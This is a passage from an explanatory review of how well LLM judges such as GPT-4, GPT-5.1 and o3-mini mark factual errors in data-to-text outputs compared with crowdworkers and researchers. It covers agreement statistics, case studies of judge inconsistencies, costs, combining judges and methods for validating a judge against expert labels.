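| Domain | Correlation over four systems | Errors per text, researchers | Errors per text, GPT-5.1 |
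|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.52 |
| Weather | 0.94 | 2.44 | 4.25 |
| Health statistics | 0.90 | 1.46 | 2.02 |
| Wikidata entities | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Ice hockey | 0.73 | 1.65 | 0.79 |

Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 "reliably reproduces human system rankings". That is a strong claim to base on five correlations, each over four systems and none reaching the usual threshold for significance. All five are clearly positive, which is better evidence than any one of them and would be unlikely if GPT-5.1's counts were unrelated to the researchers'. However, the five are not fully independent, because they involve mostly the same methods and the same annotators.

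The error counts are less reassuring than the correlations. GPT-5.1 marked 1.7 times as many errors as the researchers in weather, where the correlation is one of the highest, and fewer than half as many in ice hockey.

In the 12 hockey reports by the large model, each researcher marked five errors on average. GPT-5.1 had found only two errors in that model's reports on all 100 test records, so it must have left unmarked most of what the researchers marked. In the 12 hockey reports by a small model trained on WebNLG, each researcher marked about 54 errors, more than the 38 that GPT-5.1 marked in the reports of all four systems combined. GPT-5.1 may have missed errors, or it may have tolerated or grouped together things the researchers counted separately. Either way, if this judge finds only 0.02 errors per hockey report, that does not mean a careful reader would find almost nothing wrong.

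### How the choice of texts may affect the result

Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1's annotations to choose the records. They looked for records where GPT-5.1 had found only one kind of error in the large model's text, preferably one to three times. If there weren't enough such records, they used its annotations of a small model's texts instead. They must have done this for most of the hockey records, because GPT-5.1 had found only two errors in the large model's hockey reports.

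This method leaves out some of the errors that GPT-5.1 missed, and it could also select records because of GPT-5.1's false alarms. GPT-5.1's error counts for the large model would then tend to be higher than the researchers', making the best system look closer to the others than it is.

The correlations could be higher or lower for randomly chosen records. Misses that never entered the sample would make the judge look better, but smaller differences between systems would make a high correlation harder to get.

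The researchers' agreement with each other followed the same pattern as in the earlier studies. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for tokens, 0.58 for error counts per text and 0.90 for system averages. All three researchers had experience with data-to-text generation, so inexperience does not explain the low figure for tokens.

Song and colleagues did not compare GPT-5.1 with the researchers token by token or text by text, because they had no good way to merge three people's marks into one reference and considered 12 texts per system and domain too few for a stable correlation. Their results therefore support using GPT-5.1 to compare systems, but do not show whether it is better than GPT-4 at identifying which words are wrong.

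### How reliable the human marks are

The comparisons so far treat people's marks as the standard. Kasner and colleagues began to doubt this standard when they checked a sample of the judges' marks by hand. The marks they confirmed as correct overlapped with human marks of the same category on only 24% of the characters, so most of what the judges got right had counted as disagreement. The overlap was 51% when the category did not have to match.

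They then reviewed 108 of the crowdworkers' marks in the same way and judged 49 of them (45%) correct. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 36% to 55%.

This is a poor result for people who had passed a test that most candidates failed. The test may have been less selective than its low pass rate suggests. To pass, candidates needed an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' solution on five texts. The researchers agreed with each other at an average F1 of 0.44 on 12 texts, with a gamma of 0.40. Passing on so few texts therefore depends partly on luck, and people who were lucky in the test would do worse in the main task.

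The short time spent on each text may also have contributed. The crowdworkers took 129 seconds per text on average. In the 2024 study, the median time for 20 texts was 47 minutes, or about 140 seconds each. That is enough to read 118 words, the average text length in 2025, but not to check every claim in a five-day weather forecast. The weather text in the running example contains four or five claims about two days. A real forecast covers more days and measurements, and the annotator also has to mark where each error begins and ends and choose its category.

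People can do much better than this. Thomson and Reiter's basketball protocol produced error lists that were about 98% valid, but it cost $30 per report, compared with 50 cents per text for the crowdworkers in 2025. The reliability of human annotations depends on how much care and money go into them, so "agreement with people" can mean very different things.

### What a low score shows about the judge

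A judge can get a low score because its marks are wrong or because the person's are. The weather text has two errors, "warmer" and "flooding easing in the city". Suppose a person marks "warmer", misses the flooding error and wrongly marks "about 11°C", while a judge marks exactly the two errors. Each has made two marks, but they have only one in common, so the judge's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5 even though it made no mistakes.

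The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for any judge. Let *p* be the share of the person's marks that are correct, and *q* the share of the real errors that the person finds. Assume for simplicity that annotators who find the same error mark exactly the same words, and that wrong marks never coincide. Then a flawless judge has a precision of *q* and a recall of *p*, because it matches the person on every real error the person found and on nothing else. Its score is

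F1 = 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

A second person who is exactly as good as the first, but makes independent mistakes, scores lower. Each of them finds a share *q* of the real errors, so they share *q*² of them. Each also makes *q*/*p* marks per real error, and dividing the first number by the second gives

F1 = *pq*

For *p*, the review of the crowdworkers' marks suggests 0.45. Nobody measured *q*, so the table shows three possible values.

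| Share of real errors that the person finds | F1 of a flawless judge | F1 of a second, equally good person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.27 |

On these assumptions, no judge could have scored above 0.62 against the crowdworkers. o3-mini scored 0.33, which is close to what a second crowdworker would get and well below a flawless judge's score. This fits the finding that the best judges are about as good as qualified crowdworkers, but not the idea that the judges are nearly perfect and only the human marks are bad. In practice the limits would be lower, because annotators who find the same error often mark different words.

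The calculation also depends on judges and crowdworkers making mistakes independently. If both tend to miss the same errors, such as plausible claims with no basis in the data, or mark the same harmless statements as errors, the judge's score will be too high. Some of the agreement between a judge and a person is then agreement on mistakes, which no agreement score can show.

The judges do worse when compared with more careful human annotations. In the prompt comparison, which used the researchers' own annotations, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.20 and 0.25 with the base prompt, while agreement between the researchers was 0.44. The comparison is rough because the human and model scores come from different texts, but the gap is large. These two judges were among the weaker ones, and o3-mini or Claude might have come closer to the human score.

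### Checking the judges' marks directly

A person can check a judge's marks one by one without a reference. Kasner and colleagues did this for 108 data-to-text marks, 18 from each judge.

| Judge | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
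| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 14 | 13 | 26 | 3 |

Overall, 48% of the models' marks were correct, about the same as the crowdworkers' 45%. The three reasoning models did much better than the other three, with 33 of their 54 marks correct and two incorrect, compared with 19 correct and 24 incorrect among the other models' 54.

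The difference is much clearer here than in the F1 scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher F1 than DeepSeek-R1, but six of its 18 marks were incorrect, compared with one of DeepSeek's. Claude's F1 was higher partly because F1 also rises when a judge finds more errors. Claude marked 2.4 errors per text, close to the crowdworkers' 2.5, while DeepSeek marked only 1.2.

The researchers took three marks from each of the six categories for every judge, so rare categories such as incoherent text count as much as contradictions. The shares in the table therefore do not represent a judge's ordinary marks. Eighteen marks per judge are also too few to rank the three reasoning models. A review of this kind cannot reveal errors a judge failed to mark, because finding them requires checking the text against the data.

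## Where judges go wrong

When Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 of the judges' marks by hand, they also assessed the reasons the judges had given, without knowing which model had written them:

| Judge | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
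| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 18 | 2 | 31 | 4 |

The judges gave about as many correct reasons (53) as correct marks (52), but a good mark did not always come with a good reason. DeepSeek-R1 gave three incorrect reasons but made only one incorrect mark, so at least two of those reasons came with marks that were not incorrect. Seven of o3-mini's reasons were only partially correct. Some judges' reasons covered only one of several problems in the marked words, so an editor relying on them could miss the others.

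### Strictness and misreading

Kasner and colleagues think that better guidelines or examples could help with rounding, wrong categories, and marks on noise such as leftover markup. The noise examples come from the propaganda task, where the judges worked on news articles, but a data-to-text judge could react the same way to a stray file name in a record.

Guidelines alone may not be enough, since some judges already ignored the rule on subjective remarks. Some judges also justified marks by pointing to facts missing from the text, which doesn't help decide whether the marked words are true. When GPT-4o marked a passage as an error and then called it correct in its own reason, another rule would not have let it withdraw the mark.

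Judges also misread the data. In one case, a judge marked the wind speed as not checkable on the grounds that the data had no wind speed measurements, when it did. The mark would have been right if the measurements had been missing, so the judge applied the correct rule to the wrong facts. A more lenient prompt might suppress the mark, but it would not make the judge find the measurements. Kasner and colleagues see such cases as a sign of deeper problems with understanding the data.

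The judge's reason is false here but still useful, because an editor who reads "no wind data" can look for the wind field in the data and dismiss the mark within seconds.

### Whether reasons affect the verdict

A judge can also give a convincing reason that didn't influence its decision. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tested this with three open models that evaluated summaries and stories. Each model listed errors, giving each one an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5, and then gave the text an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers edited the list and had the model produce the score again, since the score should have changed if it depended on the list.

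Raising the severity of every error by one point changed only 13% to 34% of the scores, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers also tried adding an error that covered the whole text, had the highest severity, and "completely compromises the quality of this text". On a dataset about the factual consistency of summaries, this changed 24% to 51% of the scores. Texts that already had the lowest score could not fall further, but even texts that started with a high score did not fall to the lowest score.

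The three data-to-text studies count the errors the judge marks instead of asking it for an overall score, so this weakness does not affect their counts. If a developer asks for both a list of errors and an overall score, the list may not explain the score. Terentowicz and colleagues mention TIGERScore, a metric that avoids the problem by adding up penalties for individual errors, although it agrees less well with human ratings.

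### Different verdicts on the same fact

Kasner and Dušek published GPT-4's marks on four descriptions of the same phone, the Gigabyte GSmart Mika M3. GPT-4 compared each description with the same record, so it should have treated a given fact in the same way each time. On four facts it did not:

| Fact | Llama 2's text | Mistral's text | Zephyr's text | GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-megapixel front camera | Not checkable | Accepted | Accepted | Not checkable |
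| Available in Navy Blue | Not checkable | Misleading | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5-inch display | Contradiction | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Released in November 2014 | Month not given | Contradiction | Not mentioned | Accepted |

At least six of these 14 verdicts must be wrong, whatever the record contains. They show that GPT-4 sometimes failed to find or recognise a value that it found when checking another description. The table leaves out the facts on which GPT-4 was consistent, so six in 14 is not its general error rate. The crowdworkers accepted all four facts wherever they appeared.

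GPT-4 showed the same inconsistency on captions for a chart of life expectancy in Djibouti. It accepted "62.3049 years in 2021" in one caption but marked 62.3 or 62.30 as a contradiction in the other three, even though it was told to allow rounding. It also objected when captions called the increase "steady", which the crowdworkers let pass. One of those captions mentioned "some fluctuations in between", so GPT-4 may well have been right to object to that one.

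GPT-4 could also accept claims that contradicted each other. For a hockey game that HC Norilsk won 5–1, it accepted one report in which the first period ended 0–0 and two in which Norilsk scored twice in that period. It therefore left at least one error unmarked.

### Marking too much

GPT-4 reported more contradictions than people did, but fewer statements that were not checkable. In Llama 2's texts, it counted 2.79 contradictions per text and the crowdworkers counted 1.57. For statements that were not checkable, the figures were 0.91 and 1.25. Averages over all four generators show the same pattern in every domain:

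| Domain | Contradictions, crowdworkers | Contradictions, GPT-4 | Not checkable, crowdworkers | Not checkable, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 3.93 | 6.87 | 1.57 | 0.72 |
| Phones | 0.43 | 1.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Health statistics | 1.51 | 2.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Ice hockey | 1.16 | 1.53 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Wikidata entities | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Some of the extra contradictions may be statements that people had marked as not checkable. This cannot explain most of the difference, because across all domains GPT-4 reported 1.23 more contradictions per text than people did, but only 0.35 fewer statements that were not checkable.

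The difference was largest for phones, where GPT-4 counted more than four times as many contradictions as the crowdworkers did. Depending on the generator, GPT-4 found at least one error of any kind in 94% to 99% of the phone descriptions, while the crowdworkers found one in 57% to 74%. A developer who used GPT-4 to decide which of these descriptions needed a human check would have flagged almost all of them.

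The crowdworkers may have missed some of these errors, since reading a long specification is tedious. But in Kasner and colleagues' translation task, all six judges also marked more errors per text than professional translators did. The translators left 66% of the texts unmarked, while the judges left between 6% and 50% unmarked.

GPT-4o seems to have had a habit of returning about two marks, whatever the text:

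| Task | Average words per text | Marks per text, people | Marks per text, GPT-4o | Marks per text, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 26 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Data-to-text | 118 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Propaganda | 914 | 14.2 | 2.4 | 18.5 |

Gemini's error counts rose and fell with the human counts, but GPT-4o's stayed at about two per text. That was too many for short translations and far too few for long news articles. GPT-4o's average in data-to-text looks reasonable only because people also happened to mark about two errors per text there.

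### Missing errors

Judges with the same average number of marks can also distribute them differently. For the data-to-text task, the table shows how many texts each annotator left unmarked and how many marks it made in the others. The recall figures use the crowdworkers' marks as the reference and count a match only if the categories agree.

| Annotator | Texts left unmarked | Marks per marked text | Recall |
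|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 28.8% | 3.5 | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.4% | 2.9 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5% | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2% | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 35.6% | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 28.9% | 3.0 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o marked at least one error in almost every text, including many that the crowdworkers considered free of errors, so it was too strict with good texts. But it also made fewer marks per marked text than any other annotator, so it was too lenient with bad ones.

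DeepSeek-R1 had about the same recall as GPT-4o with 39% fewer marks, so a larger share of its marks were correct. But it left nearly half the texts unmarked, so the absence of marks is weak evidence that a text has no errors.

Even a flawless judge would reach a recall of only about 0.45 against these crowdworkers' labels, so Claude's recall of 0.30 does not mean that it missed 70% of the real errors. All six judges scored below 0.45, which suggests that they did miss real errors, but that figure is too rough an estimate to work out how many.

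Invented details are easy to miss when they sound natural. One report on the Norilsk game mentioned "two quick goals" in the first period. A crowdworker marked "quick" as not checkable, but GPT-4 did not. If the record gives only the number of goals in each period, as the study's other hockey records do, it can't show how quickly the goals were scored.

An evaluation can also miss errors because the judge's answer is incomplete. Song and colleagues report that answers sometimes broke off early or got stuck in repetition. Their program then used the last valid JSON it had received as the final judgment. This prevents one bad answer from stopping the evaluation, but any errors the judge had not yet listed are lost, and the error count doesn't show that the list was incomplete.

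### The Niemegk forecast

Kasner and Dušek also published annotations of four forecasts for Niemegk, the German town whose repeated rainfall figures caused trouble for string matching. A crowdworker's marks and GPT-4's are almost equal in number:

| Forecast by | Marks, crowdworker | Marks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 11 | 9 |
| Zephyr | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 26 |

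Checking a calendar settles some of the disputed points. Zephyr's forecast begins on "Thursday, January 3", but the researchers downloaded the data on 3 January 2024, which was a Wednesday. The crowdworker and GPT-4 both marked the wrong weekday. The same forecast also gives temperatures for the following Tuesday and Wednesday. A five-day forecast from 3 January ends on Monday 8 January, so the data cannot cover those days. The crowdworker called the statement not checkable, which fits the lack of data, while GPT-4 called it a contradiction.

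Llama 2's only marked error was "The rain will last for 3 hours". The weather service reports how much rain falls in each three-hour period, and Llama 2 seems to have reported the length of that period as the duration of the rain. Both annotators marked this error, but the crowdworker labelled it not checkable and GPT-4 labelled it misleading, so hard F1 counts it as a disagreement.

Both annotators marked the temperature range for 4 January in GPT-3.5's forecast as an error, probably correctly. The forecast gives a high of 9.55 °C for that day, but two other forecasts give that temperature for 3 January, and neither annotator objected to it there.

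Mistral's forecast is harder to judge. It gives one temperature per day: 9.55, 8.2, 6.37, 2.17 and −0.89 °C. GPT-3.5's forecast gives 2.17 °C as the low on 4 January and −0.89 °C as the low on 5 January, but Mistral's gives them for 6 and 7 January. Zephyr's forecast also puts −0.89 °C on Friday, which was 5 January. Mistral may therefore have taken consecutive readings from the record and assigned one to each day. The forecast for Goulding in the study by Song and colleagues has the same kind of error, with an evening temperature moved to the next day.

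The two annotators disagreed about 6 January. The crowdworker rejected Mistral's 2.17 °C and accepted GPT-3.5's range of −0.32 to 1.69 °C, while GPT-4 did the opposite. Each annotator's judgements are consistent with each other, since 2.17 °C lies outside the range, but the crowdworker's fit the other forecasts better. If Mistral did shift the readings, GPT-4 accepted a real temperature from the wrong day.

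GPT-4 also marked the temperatures for all five days in GPT-3.5's forecast, while the crowdworker marked only two of them. The forecast gives daily lows and ranges, and checking these means finding the lowest and highest of several readings. GPT-4 may have compared each low or range with a single reading instead, which would make even a correct range look wrong. This is a guess, because the published marks do not include GPT-4's reasons.

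Neither annotator's marks are a reliable answer key. In Mistral's forecast, the crowdworker marked "3-hour precipitation" as not checkable on one day and as a contradiction on the next, although it is probably the name of the measurement. The similar totals of 25 and 26 marks are therefore weak evidence that either annotator was right.

### Long records of numbers

Weather forecasts are difficult partly because the judge has to find the right number among many similar ones. Even in the shortened records that Song and colleagues used, a forecast covers 15 points in time, each with several measurements. The table compares the length of the records with the number of errors two newer judges found, relative to the researchers' count. A ratio of 2 means the judge marked twice as many errors as the researchers on average.

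| Domain | Average tokens per record | GPT-5.1, ratio | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entities | 122 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Ice hockey | 335 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Phones | 1,280 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Weather | 3,294 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Health statistics | 3,742 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Both judges counted more errors than the researchers did, by the widest margin in the two domains with the longest records, and they labelled most of the errors there as contradictions. Length may be only part of the cause, because these records also consist of series of similar numbers, while a phone specification has a named field for each value.

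The researchers may also have missed errors in these long series, since they had to compare dozens of numbers. The two judges agreed moderately about which words were wrong in weather forecasts, with a correlation of 0.53 across the outputs of 14 systems, so their extra marks are probably not all random. But two models can make the same mistake, so only checking the marks against the readings would show how many are correct.

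The 2024 results for phones show that a judge can mark too much even when the record is not long. The low ratios for hockey suggest that a judge can also miss errors when the record is short.

### Relying on remembered facts

A language model learns many facts in training, and when used as a judge, it might rely on them instead of the data. It could then accept a true statement that the data do not support, or reject a statement that matches the data but conflicts with what it learned.

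In one published example, GPT-4 and a crowdworker marked different details as not checkable. Llama 2 had described Driven Brands, an American car-service company, from a short Wikidata record, and had added the location of its headquarters, its founding year, and several of its brands, such as Maaco and Meineke. GPT-4 marked the headquarters and the founding year but not the brands, which the crowdworker did mark.

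GPT-4 may have accepted the brands because its training data linked them to the company, or it may have missed them. Its training data does not explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4 also marked as an error Llama 2's correct statement that Driven Brands has its headquarters in Charlotte, North Carolina.

Memorization also doesn't explain the inconsistent verdicts on the Mika M3. A judge that had memorized the phone's specifications would be more likely to accept the claim about its front camera than to label it not checkable. A simpler explanation is that the judge failed to find the value in the record.

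The 2025 prompt by Kasner and colleagues may have encouraged judges to rely on what they learned in training. Its hint about Google and ChatGPT begins with "Annotate only according to your own knowledge", which a language model could read as permission to do so. An instruction to use only the supplied data would be clearer, although none of the three studies measured its effect.

A direct test would need records that conflict with well-known facts, such as the GEM record in which Lady Gaga was born in 1961. One text would repeat that year and another would give her real year of birth, 1986. A judge that relied on the data would accept the first text and mark the second as a contradiction, and one that relied on memory would do the reverse.

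## Choosing, combining and checking judges

A developer who wants to use an LLM judge despite these mistakes has to pick a model and measure how often it is wrong on the texts they want to check. Even expensive judges cost much less than human annotators, so price is rarely a reason to reject one.

### What judging costs

In the 2025 study by Kasner and colleagues, annotating 1,000 texts cost $500 with crowdworkers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. A year earlier, Kasner and Dušek had found a smaller gap, estimating that human annotation cost about ten times as much as GPT-4. Their crowdworkers earned £9 an hour and typically spent 47 minutes on 20 texts, which comes to about £350 per 1,000 texts before platform fees. GPT-4 would therefore have cost about £35 ($45) per 1,000.

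Newer judges are not always cheaper. Song and colleagues spent about $500 in total on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for their 2026 study. Each judge checked the texts of at least 14 systems for 500 records, so together they made at least 14,000 judgements, at no more than about 3.6 cents each. That upper limit is ten times the price per judgement of o3-mini.

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, and written tokens usually cost several times more. Suppose the prices are $1 and $8 per million. A weather record, its forecast and the instructions take about 4,000 tokens, which cost 0.4 cents. A short list of errors might take 200 tokens, which cost 0.16 cents. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, that adds 1.6 cents and nearly quadruples the total.

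Song and colleagues attribute their costs mainly to the long records, the detailed instructions and the use of two judges. They also allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer, and an answer of that length would cost 13 cents at the prices above. The price per token matters too. Although o3-mini reasons before it answers and Claude did not, o3-mini cost about a third as much.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is the safer first choice because, among the six judges from 2025, the reasoning models made far fewer wrong marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did well without reasoning, may suit a developer who cares more about finding errors than avoiding false alarms.

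Dušek (2026), in *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs*, the slides for a talk given in June, still rates proprietary and reasoning models as better, but warns that performance depends on the task. The slides also cover an evaluation on newly created Wikipedia tables, where older trained metrics had a correlation of only 0.11 with human judgements, compared with 0.53 for an LLM. Trained metrics are cheaper to run, but these results suggest that they are a poor substitute when the data are new.

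### Adding a second judge

A second judge shows whether a ranking of generators depends on which model did the judging. Song and colleagues calculated the correlation between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro over the output of 14 systems:

| Errors counted | Tokens | Texts | System averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Contradictions | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Not checkable | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
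| Misleading | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Within single domains, the correlations for all errors averaged 0.55, 0.66 and 0.93, so differences between domains explain little of this agreement. The systems would have ranked much the same with either judge.

The error categories are less dependable. In the 48 weather forecasts that the researchers also annotated, GPT-5.1 marked 20 statements as not checkable and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as not checkable and 57 as misleading. A developer who switched from GPT-5.1 to Gemini might wrongly conclude that the generator was producing fewer uncheckable statements and more misleading ones. Total counts are safer to compare, although Gemini's total was also 40% higher.

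Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Their system averages had a correlation of 0.92 for ice hockey, where both reported fewer errors than the researchers, and 0.91 for weather, where both reported more. In the running example, two models might both accept "flooding easing in the city" because it sounds like an ordinary forecast.

This limits what a developer gains by combining marks. Suppose each judge finds 60% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, 84% of the errors are marked by at least one judge and 36% by both. Keeping every mark finds more errors, while keeping only the shared ones removes most false alarms. But if neither judge can detect 30% of the errors, together they find only 69%, so the second judge adds 9 percentage points instead of 24. Sending people the texts on which the judges disagree would not uncover those undetectable errors either.

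### Judges that check their own writing

Kasner and Dušek did not use their judge model to generate texts, because studies from 2023 and 2024 had found that LLMs favoured their own output. In fact-checking, a judge that shares the generator's misreadings of the data may be a bigger problem than one that prefers a familiar style. For example, a model that mistakes a three-hour measurement period for the duration of the rain when it writes a forecast may make the same mistake when it checks a forecast.

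The judges in these studies showed no obvious favouritism towards models from the same company. GPT-4 marked 74% more errors than the crowdworkers did in texts by GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI, but only 7% to 39% more in texts by the three open models. In four of the five domains in the 2026 results, GPT-5.1 counted more errors in texts by GPT-4.1 than in texts by the best small Qwen model. This evidence is indirect, because neither judge assessed its own texts and nobody annotated GPT-4.1's texts by hand.

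The simplest precaution is to use a judge and a generator from different companies. If that is impossible, people can mark the errors in some texts by the judge's own model and some by another generator. A judge that is biased towards its own writing will miss a larger share of the errors in its own texts than in the other generator's.

### When the judge picks the winner

Developers often try several versions of a generator and keep the one with the fewest errors. The chosen version's measured error rate is then too low on average, because chance probably helped it win. For example, if eight versions all truly average 1.0 errors per text, and their measured averages vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15, the lowest measured average will typically be about 0.79.

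Song and colleagues faced this problem when choosing among their distilled models, which are small models trained on texts written by a larger one. In each domain they compared at least eight models, mainly by GPT-5.1's error counts on the test records. They then reported counts from the same judge and records. They also considered Gemini's verdicts and the share of texts with any error. For phones, these other measures led them to pick a model with 0.65 errors per text over one with 0.47.

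The researchers' human annotation offers a partial check. The table compares the number of errors per text for the chosen distilled models and the best large model. GPT-5.1's figures come from 100 records per domain, and the researchers' figures come from 12.

| Domain | GPT-5.1: distilled | GPT-5.1: large | Researchers: distilled | Researchers: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entities | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
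| Ice hockey | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Weather | 2.01 | 1.86 | 1.67 | 0.78 |
| Phones | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| Health statistics | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.25 |

GPT-5.1 judged the large model better in four domains, while the researchers judged the distilled one better in three. The choice of records may explain some of this disagreement, because it put the large model at a disadvantage. For the same reason, readers cannot tell from the table how much the selection made the distilled models look better than they are. The researchers did confirm that the distilled models made far fewer errors than the other small models.

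Testing the winner on new records removes the effect of luck, but a generator whose errors the judge misses will win again. Only a human check of the winner's output can reveal those errors.

### Open-weight judges

*OpeNLGauge* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) points out that companies sometimes withdraw closed models or change them without explanation. Nobody can then repeat an evaluation or compare a new generator fairly with an old one. Developers can keep a copy of an open-weight model's files, so the same judge remains available.

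OpeNLGauge is a judge built entirely from such models. It works in two stages:

1. Five models with 27 to 123 billion parameters each read the input and the text. They list the errors with an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5, and rate the text as a whole.
2. A sixth model, Llama 3.3, merges marks that refer to the same problem and tidies up the format. The final score is the average of the five ratings.

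The program leaves out a model's error list if its rating is at least two standard deviations and at least one point from the average. With five ratings this almost never happens, because a rating can be two standard deviations from the average only if the other four are identical. The rule therefore hardly protects against a model that invents errors.

Five experts checked the marks on 40 computer-generated basketball reports. They also checked the marks from an 8-billion-parameter version, which the researchers had trained on the large version's annotations, and from TIGERScore, the older metric that adds up penalties.

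| Judge | Marks | On real errors | With correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpeNLGauge, six models | 366 | 303 (83%) | 230 (63%) |
| OpeNLGauge, 8 billion parameters | 308 | 221 (72%) | 119 (39%) |
| TIGERScore | 65 | 21 (32%) | 25 (38%) |

These are good results for models that run on two graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each. However, the 83% describes only the errors that OpeNLGauge marked. It found about 7.6 real errors per report, while the neural systems in the basketball study by Thomson and colleagues made 17 to 24 per report. If the 40 reports had a similar number of errors, OpeNLGauge missed more than half of them.

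The benefit of using several models was modest. On a dataset about the factual consistency of summaries, the combined score had an average correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.65 for the best of the five models alone and 0.64 for GPT-4. Kartáč and colleagues also tried every smaller combination. On some datasets a few of these did better than all five together, but none did so consistently. A developer with little hardware could reasonably start with one good open model and add others only if a test shows a gain.

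### From error lists to a report

A judge that checks 1,000 forecasts may return thousands of errors, too many for a developer to read. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to condense such findings into a short report of the common problems and how often each occurs.

For each faulty text, the model describes the most important problem in one or two sentences. It then goes through these descriptions one at a time, with the report so far in the prompt. If a description fits an existing type of problem, the program adds one to that type's count. Otherwise the model names and describes a new type. For example, the description "Tuesday's high is below Monday's" might start a type called "wrong comparison between days", and a later description of a false claim about strengthening wind would be counted under the same type.

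The researchers tested the method on 297 texts from 12 datasets, including translations, maths problems and answers to questions. GPT-4o's description matched the human annotator's in 66% of cases overall, ranging from 19% for questions from lifestyle forums to 94% for turning pizza orders into structured data. Another LLM judged whether the descriptions matched, and it agreed with a person in 85% to 90% of the cases they both assessed.

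Grouping the problems was harder. GPT-4o scored 0.73 for artificial problem descriptions but only 0.14 for the real ones, on a measure where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. People may also group the same problems differently, so a low score does not make a report useless. But a developer should not rely on the exact counts.

None of the datasets was data-to-text, and the method gives the model a correct answer for comparison, which a reference-free evaluation does not have. A developer could instead skip the first step and group the reasons the judge has already written. The report would then include the judge's false alarms, which could be useful because a large group called "rounded temperatures" would suggest that the judge's prompt needs work.

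### How to check a judge

Kasner and colleagues advise validating a judge on a sample that experts have labelled. However, according to Dušek, a survey of hallucination research found that 44% of evaluations by LLMs had no human check.

The sample should be random. The experts should label it without seeing the judge's marks, because otherwise they may overlook the same errors as the judge. Two experts per text are better than one, because they can discuss their differences and agree on a final list. factgenie, an open-source tool that grew out of the interface of the 2024 study, displays the data beside the text, collects marks from both people and LLMs, and includes tools for analysing them.

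The developer then compares the two lists claim by claim, so that "warmer" and "Tuesday will be warmer" count as the same error. When only the judge has marked something, an expert should look again, since people miss errors too. Suppose 100 texts contain 80 real errors and the judge makes 90 marks, 60 of them correct:

- The share of false alarms is 30/90, or 33%.
- The share of missed errors is 20/80, or 25%.

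With a sample of this size, the true shares could be roughly 24% to 44% and 17% to 35%. The two results also help to correct the judge's total. If *M* is the number of marks on a larger set of similar texts, the estimated number of real errors is

*M* × (share of marks that are correct) / (share of errors found)

For 900 marks, this gives 900 × 0.67 / 0.75, or about 800 errors.

When errors are rare, a random sample is a poor way to estimate what share of them the judge misses, because 100 good texts may contain only two or three errors. In that case, the developer can plant errors, for example by changing "cooler" to "warmer" in correct forecasts, and count how many the judge finds. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so this test probably overestimates the judge's accuracy.

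If individual texts matter, people can correct the judge's marks before anyone acts on them, a use that Kasner and colleagues suggest for LLM annotations. The hybrid system in the 2021 basketball competition supports the idea, since it was far less precise without its human reviewer. But a reviewer who looks only at the marked words will not find errors the judge missed, so some texts still need a full reading.

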